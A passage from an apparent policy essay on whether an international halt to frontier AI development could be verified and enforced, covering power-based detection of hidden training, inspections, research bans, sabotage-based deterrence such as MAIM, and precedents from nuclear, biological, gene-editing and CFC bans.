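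| Secure hardware | How many operations a chip has performed, or whether it had permission | Years away |

Power consumption can reveal training because thousands of chips work in step. They compute for a moment, drawing a lot of power, and then exchange results, drawing less. This cycle repeats about once a second, whereas requests to a chatbot arrive irregularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a way to find the cycle in readings from a single meter outside the operator's control. On simulated data, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs within five minutes if the operator did not try to hide them, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases.

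The team tried eight ways an operator might hide training. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87 per cent of runs that used the most effective of these, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. At that rate, daily checks of all the data centres above 10 megawatts would produce about one false alarm a day, which inspectors could easily investigate. In small experiments, hiding this way made training take 93 to 267 per cent more compute. At g = 10, that would delay the builder by three to seven months. But the team has not tested the method at a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm to training can trigger it.

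Measurements closer to the chip are more precise. Earlier researchers used examples of training to teach programs to recognise it, and these programs were right about 97 or 98 per cent of the time. But their detection rate fell as low as 43 per cent for some disguised training unlike the examples. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the current that one Nvidia H200 drew during permitted work, and had a program flag anything that looked different. The program needed no examples of training, yet it detected all 188 periods of hidden training in the tests, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

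Kimpson tested one chip and a very small model, and his imagined cheat did not adapt to the detector. The method also depends on complete and honest recordings of permitted work. If a cheating operator could tamper with them, the program might miss training without giving any sign of a problem. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 an hour. Inspectors could probably ignore most of these and react only when many chips triggered alarms together, as should happen in a large training run.

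In April 2026, Ansari wrote that no published study had measured how often power-based detection of training raises false alarms. The two papers from October and November provide some early evidence on this, but it comes only from simulations and one chip.

### Repeating the work

Another method is to repeat some of the work that an operator claims to have done. A device records everything that enters or leaves the data centre. Inspectors then choose some of the recorded requests at random, run the declared model on them in a separate cluster, and check that they get the same answers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a recorder that would not require the two sides to trust the same processor. The design assumes that inspectors have already ruled out secret connections to the data centre by other means.

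The developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals, and inspectors check the training by repeating it between some of the saved versions. They don't need to repeat much. If the records for 1 per cent of the intervals are false and inspectors choose 300 intervals at random, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the results don't match exactly. *OVIG* (2026) proposes accepting differences within a measured range and checking only part of the evidence, which reduces the work. Repeating the training confirms that the declared training took place, but cannot reveal training on chips that the inspectors don't know about.

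Amodo, a hardware company, is building a pilot system of this kind on a rack of H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The start-up Lucid Computing runs another test site, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the methods and publishes its results, including failures. Both companies hope to supply such systems, so the results of the independent attacks will be better evidence than the companies' own descriptions.

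Secure hardware would build the checks into the chip. The H100 already has a protected mode that can certify what software it is running, but Ansari says that current versions cannot do this for work spread over many chips, which includes all frontier training. A more ambitious design would put a second processor in a sealed case with the AI chip to count operations and block forbidden ones. Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. Over those five and a half years or more, the compute requirement would fall at least about 300,000-fold if g stayed at 10.

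Ansari argues that breaking the hardware should be expensive enough to deter companies and criminals, and that a state that tampered with it should leave traces for inspectors to find. The hardware would not have to be unbreakable. A laboratory with the right equipment could probably defeat the protection on a few chips, but doing the same to thousands would be very expensive.

### Inspectors now, or better technology first?

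Sceptics say a slowdown would have to wait for years of research. They argue that neither the United States nor China would let the other see its AI companies' secrets, and that the tools that could check compliance without revealing them are not yet reliable enough against a state that tries to evade them. Harris rejects a treaty partly for this reason.

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection" instead. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the leading AI companies of both countries. They could enter the data centres, question employees, and read the companies' messages, code and records of chip use, but not change anything. Most of these companies already record what their employees and chips do, so the inspectors would mainly need permission to see the records. They could also use AI systems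 to search the records for suspicious activity.

Such inspectors could enforce rules that can't be checked by measuring power use, which doesn't show whether an experiment is meant to make a model safer or more capable. Choussat and Khoja suggest, for example, limiting how long AI agents may work on their own, or allowing further training for medicine but not for AI research. They say all this needs political will but no new inventions.

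One answer to the worry that inspectors would learn companies' secrets is that states can already steal most of them. This is only partly convincing, because an inspector who can read everything gets all of a company's methods at once, while a spy might get some of them with effort and luck. Knowing those methods could also shorten the time a government would need to build a prohibited AI if it later left the agreement. However, a technical lead is worth less if neither side may use it to build stronger models.

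Inspectors would also depend on records from systems that the companies run. A power meter outside the companies' control would help check those records. Whole-lab inspection covers only known companies. To find hidden projects, Choussat and Khoja would compare chip makers' sales records with the chips at declared sites, then look at satellite images and electricity use. Like the other plans, theirs is weaker when sites are small.

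Choussat and Khoja are probably right that, for known companies, governments need not wait for more research. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, similarly concludes that many agreements could be verified without speculative advances, though some would first need large investments. More research would mainly make inspections less intrusive, and so easier for governments to accept. It would do less to help find hidden chips.

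### Checking limits on research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check whether people are obeying a ban on AI research. Governments could quickly introduce several of them, including interviews with researchers, ordinary intelligence work and rewards for whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them over $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to the families of people who report secret AI projects. At companies known to have the skills for banned research, AI systems could read code and notes and show only suspicious material to a person. Inspectors would have to make sure these systems were competent and that nobody could deceive them.

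Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s, and a cluster of that size was enough for about half of the innovations in Barnett's study. But a secret group would need more chips to test its ideas at scale, and if inspectors review the code of every large training run, the group could not use monitored chips for this without risking detection.

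Scher informally guesses that making frontier research a crime would cut the total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If effort fell to 10 per cent and the logarithm of g fell in proportion, a g of 10 would become 10^0.1, or about 1.26, and every duration in the table would be ten times as long. Inspectors who could find only sites with more than 10,000 chips would then have about six years instead of seven months. If g stayed at 10, learning to find sites with 1,000 chips would add only one year.

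That guess is speculative, and progress might fall less than effort, because the remaining researchers would concentrate on the most promising ideas. Still, the calculation suggests a moderately effective research ban could help more than much better satellites. But once AI systems do most of the research, a secret project might need few people, which would leave fewer potential whistleblowers, and anyone with the right weights and enough chips could run copies of its AI researchers.

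Scher warns that governments could misuse many of these measures to spy on citizens or suppress legitimate research. The risk is small for whistleblower programmes and much larger for monitoring every researcher's computer, which would give a government that already monitors its critics a new excuse to do so.

### What the two countries could agree to check

In November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint study of how the US and China might verify AI agreements (Shih, Song et al., 2026). It recommends turning broad goals into specific claims that the other side can check, and describes three approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, that could complement one another. Shih and colleagues think that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research, tests,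 and talks with officials and companies. They are more cautious than Choussat and Khoja, partly because they consider what both governments could accept as well as what is technically possible.

Some Chinese researchers are also interested in verification methods that protect secrets. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, points out that cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. However, *OVIG* describes current proof systems as costly and hard to use at scale for training large models. IFP recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, which would at least let both countries test methods before they need them.

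The two governments would also have to choose which claims to check. One example from Amodo is the claim that a group of chips is running only inference, which inspectors might confirm by measuring the chips' power use and repeating their work. A claim that nobody in a country is trying to build a superintelligence would cover much more, but no instrument can confirm it. An agreement limited to the first kind of claim would be easier to verify, but informants and intelligence agencies would have to detect secret research and undeclared chips.

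## Could the threat of sabotage or force deter a builder?

Once a forbidden project is found, someone still has to act to stop it, and a builder who expects that may decide not to start. Deterrence means discouraging an action by threatening to make it fail or to punish whoever takes it. It doesn't require a treaty, so it appeals to people who doubt that the United States and China will ever sign one.

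For a threat to work, several things have to be true at once. Both sides must recognise the line that the builder may not cross. The side making the threat has to notice a crossing early enough to respond and have some means of stopping the project, and the builder has to believe that it would use them. The builder also needs some assurance that it will be safe if it holds back, because a government that expects an attack either way loses nothing by going ahead.

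### How strong the threat has to be

Suppose that a finished system is worth B to the builder, that the chance of being stopped and punished is p, and that this would cost the builder C. The builder gains B with probability 1 − p and loses C with probability p. If holding back is worth nothing either way, the threat deters when

(1 − p)B − pC < 0, or p > B/(B + C)

p has to be above 0.25 if the penalty is three times the prize, and above 0.91 if the prize is ten times the penalty.

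The chance p is the product of three others: that the defender notices in time, that it decides to act, and that the attack works. If these are 80, 70 and 60 per cent, p is about 0.34, which is enough in the first case but far too low in the second. For p to reach 0.91, each would have to be about 97 per cent.

Assurance changes the condition too. If a builder who holds back has a chance q of losing L to a rival who does not, the threat deters only when

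p > (B + qL)/(B + C)

If C is three times B, L equals C, and q is one half, the required p rises from 0.25 to 0.63. Once qL is as large as C, no threat can deter the builder. A government that expects its rival to dominate it could easily be in that position.

The size of C depends on the kind of threat. Strategists distinguish denial, which makes the forbidden project fail, from punishment, which hurts the builder in other ways. In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out that a state that halts its own AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys. If the threat is purely denial, C is therefore close to zero, and only a nearly certain attack deters the builder.

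A defender that could stop every attempt wouldn't need to deter anyone, but a builder with little to lose can keep trying. Even if each attempt has a 91 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one of seven succeeds is almost even.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known plan of this kind comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state with the only superintelligence could develop weapons that overcome its rivals' nuclear forces, while a state that lost control of one would endanger everyone. Rivals would rather sabotage the project than accept either outcome. If every state knows this, none will make an open bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear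 doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Under the plan, a state would begin with espionage, then secretly interfere with training runs, then launch open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the builder a chance to back down. The plan also calls for talks about red lines, for inspections, and for building data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer civilians.

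One attraction of mutual deterrence is that it slows both sides. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) contrasts this with a race, in which a state tries to slow its rival while speeding itself up.

Hendrycks and his co-authors present MAIM largely as a description of the great powers' current situation, because AI projects are already easy to spy on and damage. TIME's opinion article on the same plan, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, more cautiously expects MAIM to "become the default regime". MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) asks why, if MAIM already describes the situation, nobody has yet observed threats or sabotage beyond export controls. Outsiders might not see covert sabotage, but Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, finds that neither government seems to expect a sudden, decisive defeat. AI projects are therefore probably vulnerable to sabotage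 already, but there is little sign that the threat of it is deterring builders.

The nuclear analogy is also loose. Under mutual assured destruction, a country that suffers a nuclear attack can still destroy the attacker, so neither side gains by striking first. MAIM depends on striking first, and Mazarr says it inverts the logic that kept the peace in the Cold War. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that dangerous training runs and cyberattacks are harder to recognise and trace than missile launches.

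Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept most of these differences. They say that MAIM resembles American action against Iran's nuclear programme more than it resembles the Cold War, and that a builder who fears sabotage need not know who would carry it out. The second point is true of deterrence by denial, but anonymous sabotage is a poor way to communicate a red line, because a builder whose training run mysteriously fails doesn't learn which line it crossed.

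### Seeing a crossing in time

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that rivals would mostly watch chips and data centres, but the decisive advance might be a new method. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials for this reason. Progress could also happen at many sites at once and faster than spies can report it. A spy who learns enough to judge a rival's progress may also learn enough to copy it, which gives both sides a reason to be more secretive.

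A state could miss a breakthrough and might never get another chance to respond. It could also mistake a new cloud-computing network for a superintelligence project and attack it needlessly. Suppose that one large project in fifty is a real bid for superintelligence, and that an intelligence service flags 90 per cent of the real bids and 5 per cent of the others. Among 1,000 projects, it would flag 18 real bids and 49 harmless projects. If the government attacked every flagged project, almost three quarters of its targets would be harmless.

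Each side would also know that the other might attack by mistake, and could decide to strike before that happened.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers. Their reply is only partly convincing, because in a race without threats of sabotage, a false alarm would more often lead to faster research than to an attack. They also cite projections that automated research would take months or years to produce a superintelligence, which would leave time to respond, but nobody can test those projections in advance.

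To overcome poor visibility, the plan says states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, since a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't see without the inspections. The state could instead threaten other targets, such as ordinary data centres or power stations, until its rival let inspectors in. MIRI thinks this may be the only option short of war, but notes that states have good reason to resist blackmail.

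### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks's example of a line is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. A company could approach that line so gradually that no single step seemed to justify an attack. For example, the share of Anthropic's research that Claude "leads" rose steeply during 2026, and it would be hard to say when a rival should have acted. MIRI also considers this line too late, because a government would have to react after the dangerous system was at work.

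Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague red lines can still deter. American generals have suggested that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has shut down the American power grid. But there may be other reasons why nobody has tried. Everyone would also recognise the collapse of a power grid when it happened, while states may never agree about when AI-assisted research became automated.

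MIRI would instead draw the line at something physical, such as making advanced chips or gathering enough of them in one place for frontier training. A rival can see a chip factory. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis suggest in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that, as a last resort, one state alone might be able to halt chip production worldwide. They think this could delay dangerous AI by decades, even without controls on existing chips. That estimate seems optimistic, since better methods would soon make up for the lack of new chips.

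An earlier line is easier to monitor but harder to justify enforcing. Before any dangerous AI existed, a government would have to risk war over a factory whose chips might be used by hospitals and search engines.

### Reaching the project

Even with perfect intelligence about a builder's AI work, a state might be unable to stop it. Mazarr says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that a builder could put data centres underground, spread training over many places, or move it after an attack.

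Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres are hard to bury because they are so large and give off so much heat. Protecting them would take time and money that the builder could otherwise spend on research. They also think a powerful state could slow repairs by blocking the supply of chips for months or years. These points are fairly strong for projects that need 100,000 chips. They weaken as better methods reduce that number, because a small site is easier to hide and bury.

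Subtler sabotage has limits too. Developers watch a training run closely, so if an attacker corrupts the model, the developers can usually return to an earlier saved version. MIRI's writer has seen the American and Chinese teams repeatedly sabotage each other's AI projects in two war games, but has not seen the attacks do more than slow the work.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that the proposal also requires projects to be secure enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing the model, yet open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage. Few defences that stop criminals and terrorists would reliably let in rival states. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became secure against everything except missiles, deterrence would depend solely on the most dangerous threat.

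Some researchers at RAND want AI projects to be well protected. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making America's AI industry more resilient, so that a rival has less to gain from attacking it. Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States disperse and protect its data centres. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, so he thinks neither side would face a sudden reason to strike.

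Dispersing and protecting data centres might well make war less likely, but it would not prevent superintelligence, because each side would be free to continue developing it. A government that wants to be able to stop a rival by force needs the rival's data centres to stay vulnerable, and has to accept that its own will be vulnerable too.

Software is harder to destroy than hardware. An attack can interrupt a training run, but once the run is over, the builder can keep using the model with a hidden copy of the weights and a few chips. The researchers would also remember how they built it. A defender therefore has to strike before training ends, which again requires good intelligence.

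A supporter of the plan, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, counts stealing a rival's model weights as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states. Such a theft can restore the balance of power without preventing dangerous AI. If the stolen model is dangerous, two governments have it instead of one.

### The risk of war

A threat to attack a nuclear power is hard to believe. In 2018 the American government said it might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney infer that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. If the United States were the builder, it could reinforce that preference and deter China by promising massive retaliation for any sabotage. Rehman and his colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side ready to start a war over ambiguous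 signs.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that seeking total dominance is the real aggression and that sabotage is self-defence. They think this will come to seem obvious as officials understand the danger, and that the plan's gradual steps are less likely to lead to war than a sudden attack by a frightened state. If leaders believed that superintelligence threatened their survival, they might accept risks that seem absurd today. Barnett similarly argues that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own developers would probably also be willing to enforce a treaty's rules.

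But the same fear also makes getting there first seem more valuable. In the inequality, it raises p because the defender is more willing to act, but it also raises B and the expected loss from holding back. Fear alone therefore doesn't determine whether deterrence would work. Fear helps deterrence most when governments fear the AI itself, because a finished superintelligence is then worth little or nothing to its builder.

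### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Several governments have used force or sabotage to stop others from obtaining nuclear weapons. The delays varied widely.

| Attack | Damage | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor before it began operating | Iraq started a larger, secret enrichment programme, which ended only with the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections after it |
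| Al-Kibar, Syria, 2007 | Israeli aircraft destroyed a nearly finished reactor | Syria did not rebuild it |
| Stuxnet, Iran, about 2009–2010 | A computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges | Iran replaced them; estimates of the delay run from months to about two years |
| Iran, June 2025 | Israel and the United States bombed enrichment plants and other sites, and Israel killed nuclear scientists | Early American estimates of the delay ranged from a few months to two years |

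Historians disagree about the effects of the attack on Osirak. It closed off one route to a bomb, but it may also have made Iraq, which had been hesitant, determined to build one. MIRI estimates that Stuxnet damaged only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. The attacks of 2025 damaged Iran's nuclear plants, but Iran responded by restricting inspections, and inspectors could no longer confirm the whereabouts of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

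These cases also show the limits of deterrence. Iraq built the Osirak reactor and Iran built its enrichment plants even though both had reason to expect an attack. Force worked mainly by damaging what they had built, and in Iran it had to be repeated.

All three countries lacked nuclear weapons, so the attackers could strike without fearing nuclear retaliation. A closer parallel to a contest between the United States and China is the early 1960s, when American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb. They decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first weapon in October 1964.

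A builder of AI would probably recover faster than a builder of bombs, because the compute needed for a model keeps falling, by a factor of g each year. If an attack destroys a fraction f of a builder's chips, better methods make up for the loss after

ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln(g) years

At g = 10, destroying 11 per cent of the chips delays the builder by less than three weeks, and destroying 90 per cent delays it by a year. At g = 3, the delays are about six weeks and two years. The formula assumes that the builder cannot replace the lost chips but can still benefit from better methods. The delay might be longer if the attack also killed or scattered the researchers, or if it were combined with a ban on research elsewhere.

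Hendrycks and Khoja hope that sabotage can delay the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can reach an agreement they can verify. A delay of a year or two could be valuable, provided the attack did not destroy the trust that an agreement needs.

### Companies and small groups

Threats between states are a clumsy way to influence a company. China could damage an American company's data centre, but that would be an attack on the United States, and the company's managers might not expect to suffer the consequences themselves.

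A company's own government can deter it much more easily. The government knows where the offices and data centres are, and it can threaten to cut off the chips, impose fines or send managers to prison. If the managers thought the penalty was three times as bad as the prize was good, a chance of punishment above 25 per cent would deter them. But the government may want the prize too. MIRI suggests that a government could let its companies continue because it fears losing its only chance to win.

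Almost every government would want to stop a small group from building a dangerous AI, but perhaps none would know that the group exists. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would keep chips, weights and secret methods away from such groups rather than rely on threats.

Another state can put pressure on the country where the group works, and the host may then inspect its data centres more carefully. This works only if the host can find the group and is willing to act against it. In 2001 the United States demanded that the Taliban hand over the leaders of al-Qaeda, who were living openly in Afghanistan. The Taliban refused, and the United States invaded. Even a host that wanted to comply could not hand over a cluster of 16 chips in a rented office if it did not know the cluster existed.

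Deterrence would also have to work on nearly everyone. Suppose that 1,000 groups could build a dangerous AI and that each, as assumed earlier, had a 1 per cent chance of going ahead in a given year. Even if a threat deterred 99 of every 100 would-be builders, there would be about a 10 per cent chance each year that somebody tried, and a 63 per cent chance over ten years. Some of the remaining builders might expect to die anyway or not believe that the system was dangerous, and a harsher penalty would not change their minds.

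## Have states held back dangerous technologies before?

Governments have kept several technologies away from most of those who could have built them. Nuclear weapons require a national industrial programme, but biological weapons require much less. A single laboratory can attempt human cloning or heritable gene editing, and any competent chemical plant can make the gases that destroy the ozone layer. These four cases help show how much a ban's success depends on the technology being hard to build.

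### Nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 has 191 members and forbids them to acquire nuclear weapons, except for the five countries that had tested one before 1967. According to a commentary in the Taipei Times (2024), Israel, India and Pakistan refused to sign and built nuclear weapons, while North Korea signed but withdrew to build its own.

The hardest part of building a nuclear bomb is making the highly enriched uranium or plutonium. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) argues that having a civil nuclear programme makes a parallel weapons programme more likely to be detected, even though the civil programme might seem like good cover. It also argues that having a civil programme makes sanctions more costly for the country.

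In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might be able to build nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored the idea, 17 that started a weapons programme and ten that acquired deliverable weapons. The spread also slowed. According to Wellerstein's *Nuclear Proliferation*, five countries first tested a bomb between 1945 and 1964, and only three more did so in the next 42 years.

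Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risks, argues in Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* that most countries decided the bomb's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. The United States and the Soviet Union protected allies that went without it. After India's test in 1974, exporting countries tightened their controls, and the threat of sanctions or attack made a secret programme riskier. Robichaud thinks the norm against acquiring the bomb may have mattered even more. Moeed Yusuf, who reviewed early forecasts of nuclear proliferation for Brookings, says they were too pessimistic partly because they were based on which countries had the technology instead of which wanted the bomb. People who argue that AI cannot be stopped because so many could build it similarly risk overlooking how many would want to.

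Several NPT members cheated. Iraq had belonged to the treaty since 1969, and inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. But they saw only the facilities Iraq had declared, which occupied little more than a quarter of the site, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1992). The full extent of its weapons programme emerged only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War.

*Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Kelley, 2023) describes how two other programmes ended. Libya gave up its failing programme in 2003. Western intelligence agencies had watched it buy equipment from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but they were surprised to learn that it also had drawings of a bomb. South Africa built several bombs in the 1980s, before it joined the treaty. It dismantled them in secret and told the world in 1993.

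Kelley took part in the inspections in all three countries. He says the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the right to demand special inspections but almost never does, because a demand could cause a major crisis, and that it has in effect lost the right through disuse. After Iraq, the agency wrote stricter rules that give inspectors more access, but they bind only the roughly 140 states that have accepted them.

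The treaty has done little to limit the countries that already had the bomb. The two superpowers together had 57,000 nuclear weapons at the end of the Cold War, and SIPRI (2026), a Swedish research institute, estimates that the nine nuclear-armed countries had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. The treaty is also under strain. Its review conference in May 2026 ended without agreement, as did those of 2015 and 2022. According to Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, the latest one failed because of a deadlock over Iran.

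### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and nearly every country has joined. Cheating is technically much easier than with nuclear weapons, because many dangerous microbes occur in nature and the same tanks can grow them for a vaccine or a weapon. The convention has no inspectors. Negotiators spent years drafting a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of its companies and biodefence laboratories.

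The Soviet Union helped to draw up the convention and then greatly expanded its own weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and hid much of its work inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. The West learned how large the programme was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

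The Soviet Union ran one of the largest weapons programmes in history for about fifteen years before a defector exposed it, even though the United States was spending billions of dollars on spying. The programme stayed secret that long despite the number of people involved, which is a warning against relying too heavily on whistleblowers. However, Soviet employees risked far more by talking than employees of an American AI company would.

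Other countries did hold back. The United States ended its own offensive programme in 1969, before the convention existed. Its officials thought that biological weapons were unpredictable and added little to a nuclear arsenal, and that developing them further would show poorer countries a cheap way to kill large numbers of people. The convention therefore required many governments to give up weapons they did not much want.

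Small groups have found biological weapons harder to make than their low cost suggests. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists, but its attacks with anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s killed nobody. In one attack, it sprayed a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax over Tokyo. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that the sender worked at the army's biodefence laboratory. These cases suggest that skill was a barrier, and that insiders are most likely to overcome it.

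*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on the legal status of superintelligence, says that prohibition alone seldom stops a technology from spreading and may drive it underground, but it cites biological weapons as a positive example of a red line. The Soviet biological weapons programme is stronger evidence that prohibition alone is not enough than that red lines work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent for halting dangerous AI, but notes that AI may need more monitoring. The convention's main weakness was its lack of monitoring.

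### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

After researchers in Scotland cloned a sheep in 1996, many countries outlawed cloning people. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration. Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys, so the technique could probably be made to work in humans. But nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned person.

Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants can inherit. It became much easier after 2012, when scientists showed that a tool called CRISPR could cut DNA at a chosen place. Dozens of countries forbid doctors to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but no worldwide treaty does. A researcher who wants to try needs a laboratory, a fertility clinic and willing parents. The obstacles are mostly other people, such as ethics committees, funders, journal editors and colleagues.

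In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited embryos to make them resistant to HIV, and twin girls were born, followed later by a third child. He had used forged ethics papers, and several foreign scientists had known of his plans and not stopped him. The story came out that November, when a journalist found the trial in a Chinese public register shortly before He Jiankui planned to announce it. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

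Grace cites cloning and gene editing as valuable technologies that countries have barely pursued, despite having no explicit agreement with one another. Their restraint has been impressive, but their incentives to pursue these technologies were also weak. Parents can usually avoid passing on a serious inherited disease by having their embryos tested, and a government that wanted more intelligent citizens would have to wait twenty years for the children to grow up. Several American start-ups began working on heritable gene editing in 2025, so the norm may not last once somebody expects to profit from breaking it.

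He Jiankui wanted fame, so he had good reason to reveal that he had created gene-edited children. If he had only wanted to create them, the world might still not know about them.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. These gases rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 led to a ban on almost all production, from 1996 in rich countries and from 2010 in the rest. Every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty. It bars trade in CFCs with countries outside it, and a fund helps poorer countries pay to phase out the gases.

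The CFC industry was concentrated and could profit from the ban. According to *What does it take to ban a thing?*, a post on LessWrong, the American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and backed the agreement partly because it could sell substitutes in Europe. It had a head start because the United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. A commenter on the post notes that the ban came only after an alternative existed. A ban on superintelligence would leave companies with no close substitute to sell, though they could keep selling the AI they already have.

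In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of the banned gases, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Environmental investigators found Chinese factories using it to make foam because it was cheap. Scientists then used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to two provinces in eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen again.

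Scientists could find the source because CFC-11 stays in the air for about fifty years and the wind carries it across borders, so a country could not hide its emissions by keeping inspectors out of its factories. An AI training run releases nothing comparable. The damage was also small, because the extra emissions were only a few per cent of the world's peak in the 1980s. The ozone layer is still recovering and should return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040.

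### Comparing the cases

| Technology | Entry cost | Physical bottleneck | Visibility | Military value | Tolerance for a single violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Hundreds of millions of dollars or more | Enriched uranium or plutonium | High for tests and large plants, lower for hidden workshops | Very high | Some: each new holder adds to the risk of war |
| Biological weapons | Low for a crude weapon, high for a reliable one | None, apart from a few rare microbes | Low | Limited for states with nuclear weapons | Some for a secret stockpile, perhaps none for the release of a contagious agent |
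| Cloning and heritable editing | One laboratory and a clinic | None | Low until somebody talks | Almost none | High |
| CFCs | A small chemical plant | Factories and raw materials | High, after a delay of some years | None | High |
| Dangerous AI | Unknown; around $700 million to rent chips for a run like Grok 4's, and falling | Advanced chips, until better methods make large numbers unnecessary | High for large data centres, low for small ones | Potentially very high | Perhaps none |

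At present, AI looks most like nuclear weapons, because few companies can train the largest models. Only about nine American companies had enough chips for a training run like Grok 4's at the start of 2026. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that the differences matter more, because tens of companies and countries develop AI. That is a good objection to treating all AI like nuclear weapons. If the computing power needed keeps falling, a ban on AI will resemble the ban on biological weapons, because suitable equipment will be in thousands of ordinary buildings. It would also have to restrain governments that want AI much more than they wanted those weapons.

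The cases also suggest that treaty inspectors can't be expected to find most violations. Inspectors caught North Korea and Romania secretly extracting plutonium, but other violations came to light through a lost war, foreign spies, a defector, a journalist and air measurements. The Soviet biological weapons programme ran for about fifteen years before it was exposed, and the new CFC-11 emissions continued for about five. Such delays were tolerable when the damage built up slowly or the violator still had years of work to do, but they would be far too long for a training run that takes a few months.

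### What larger collections of cases suggest

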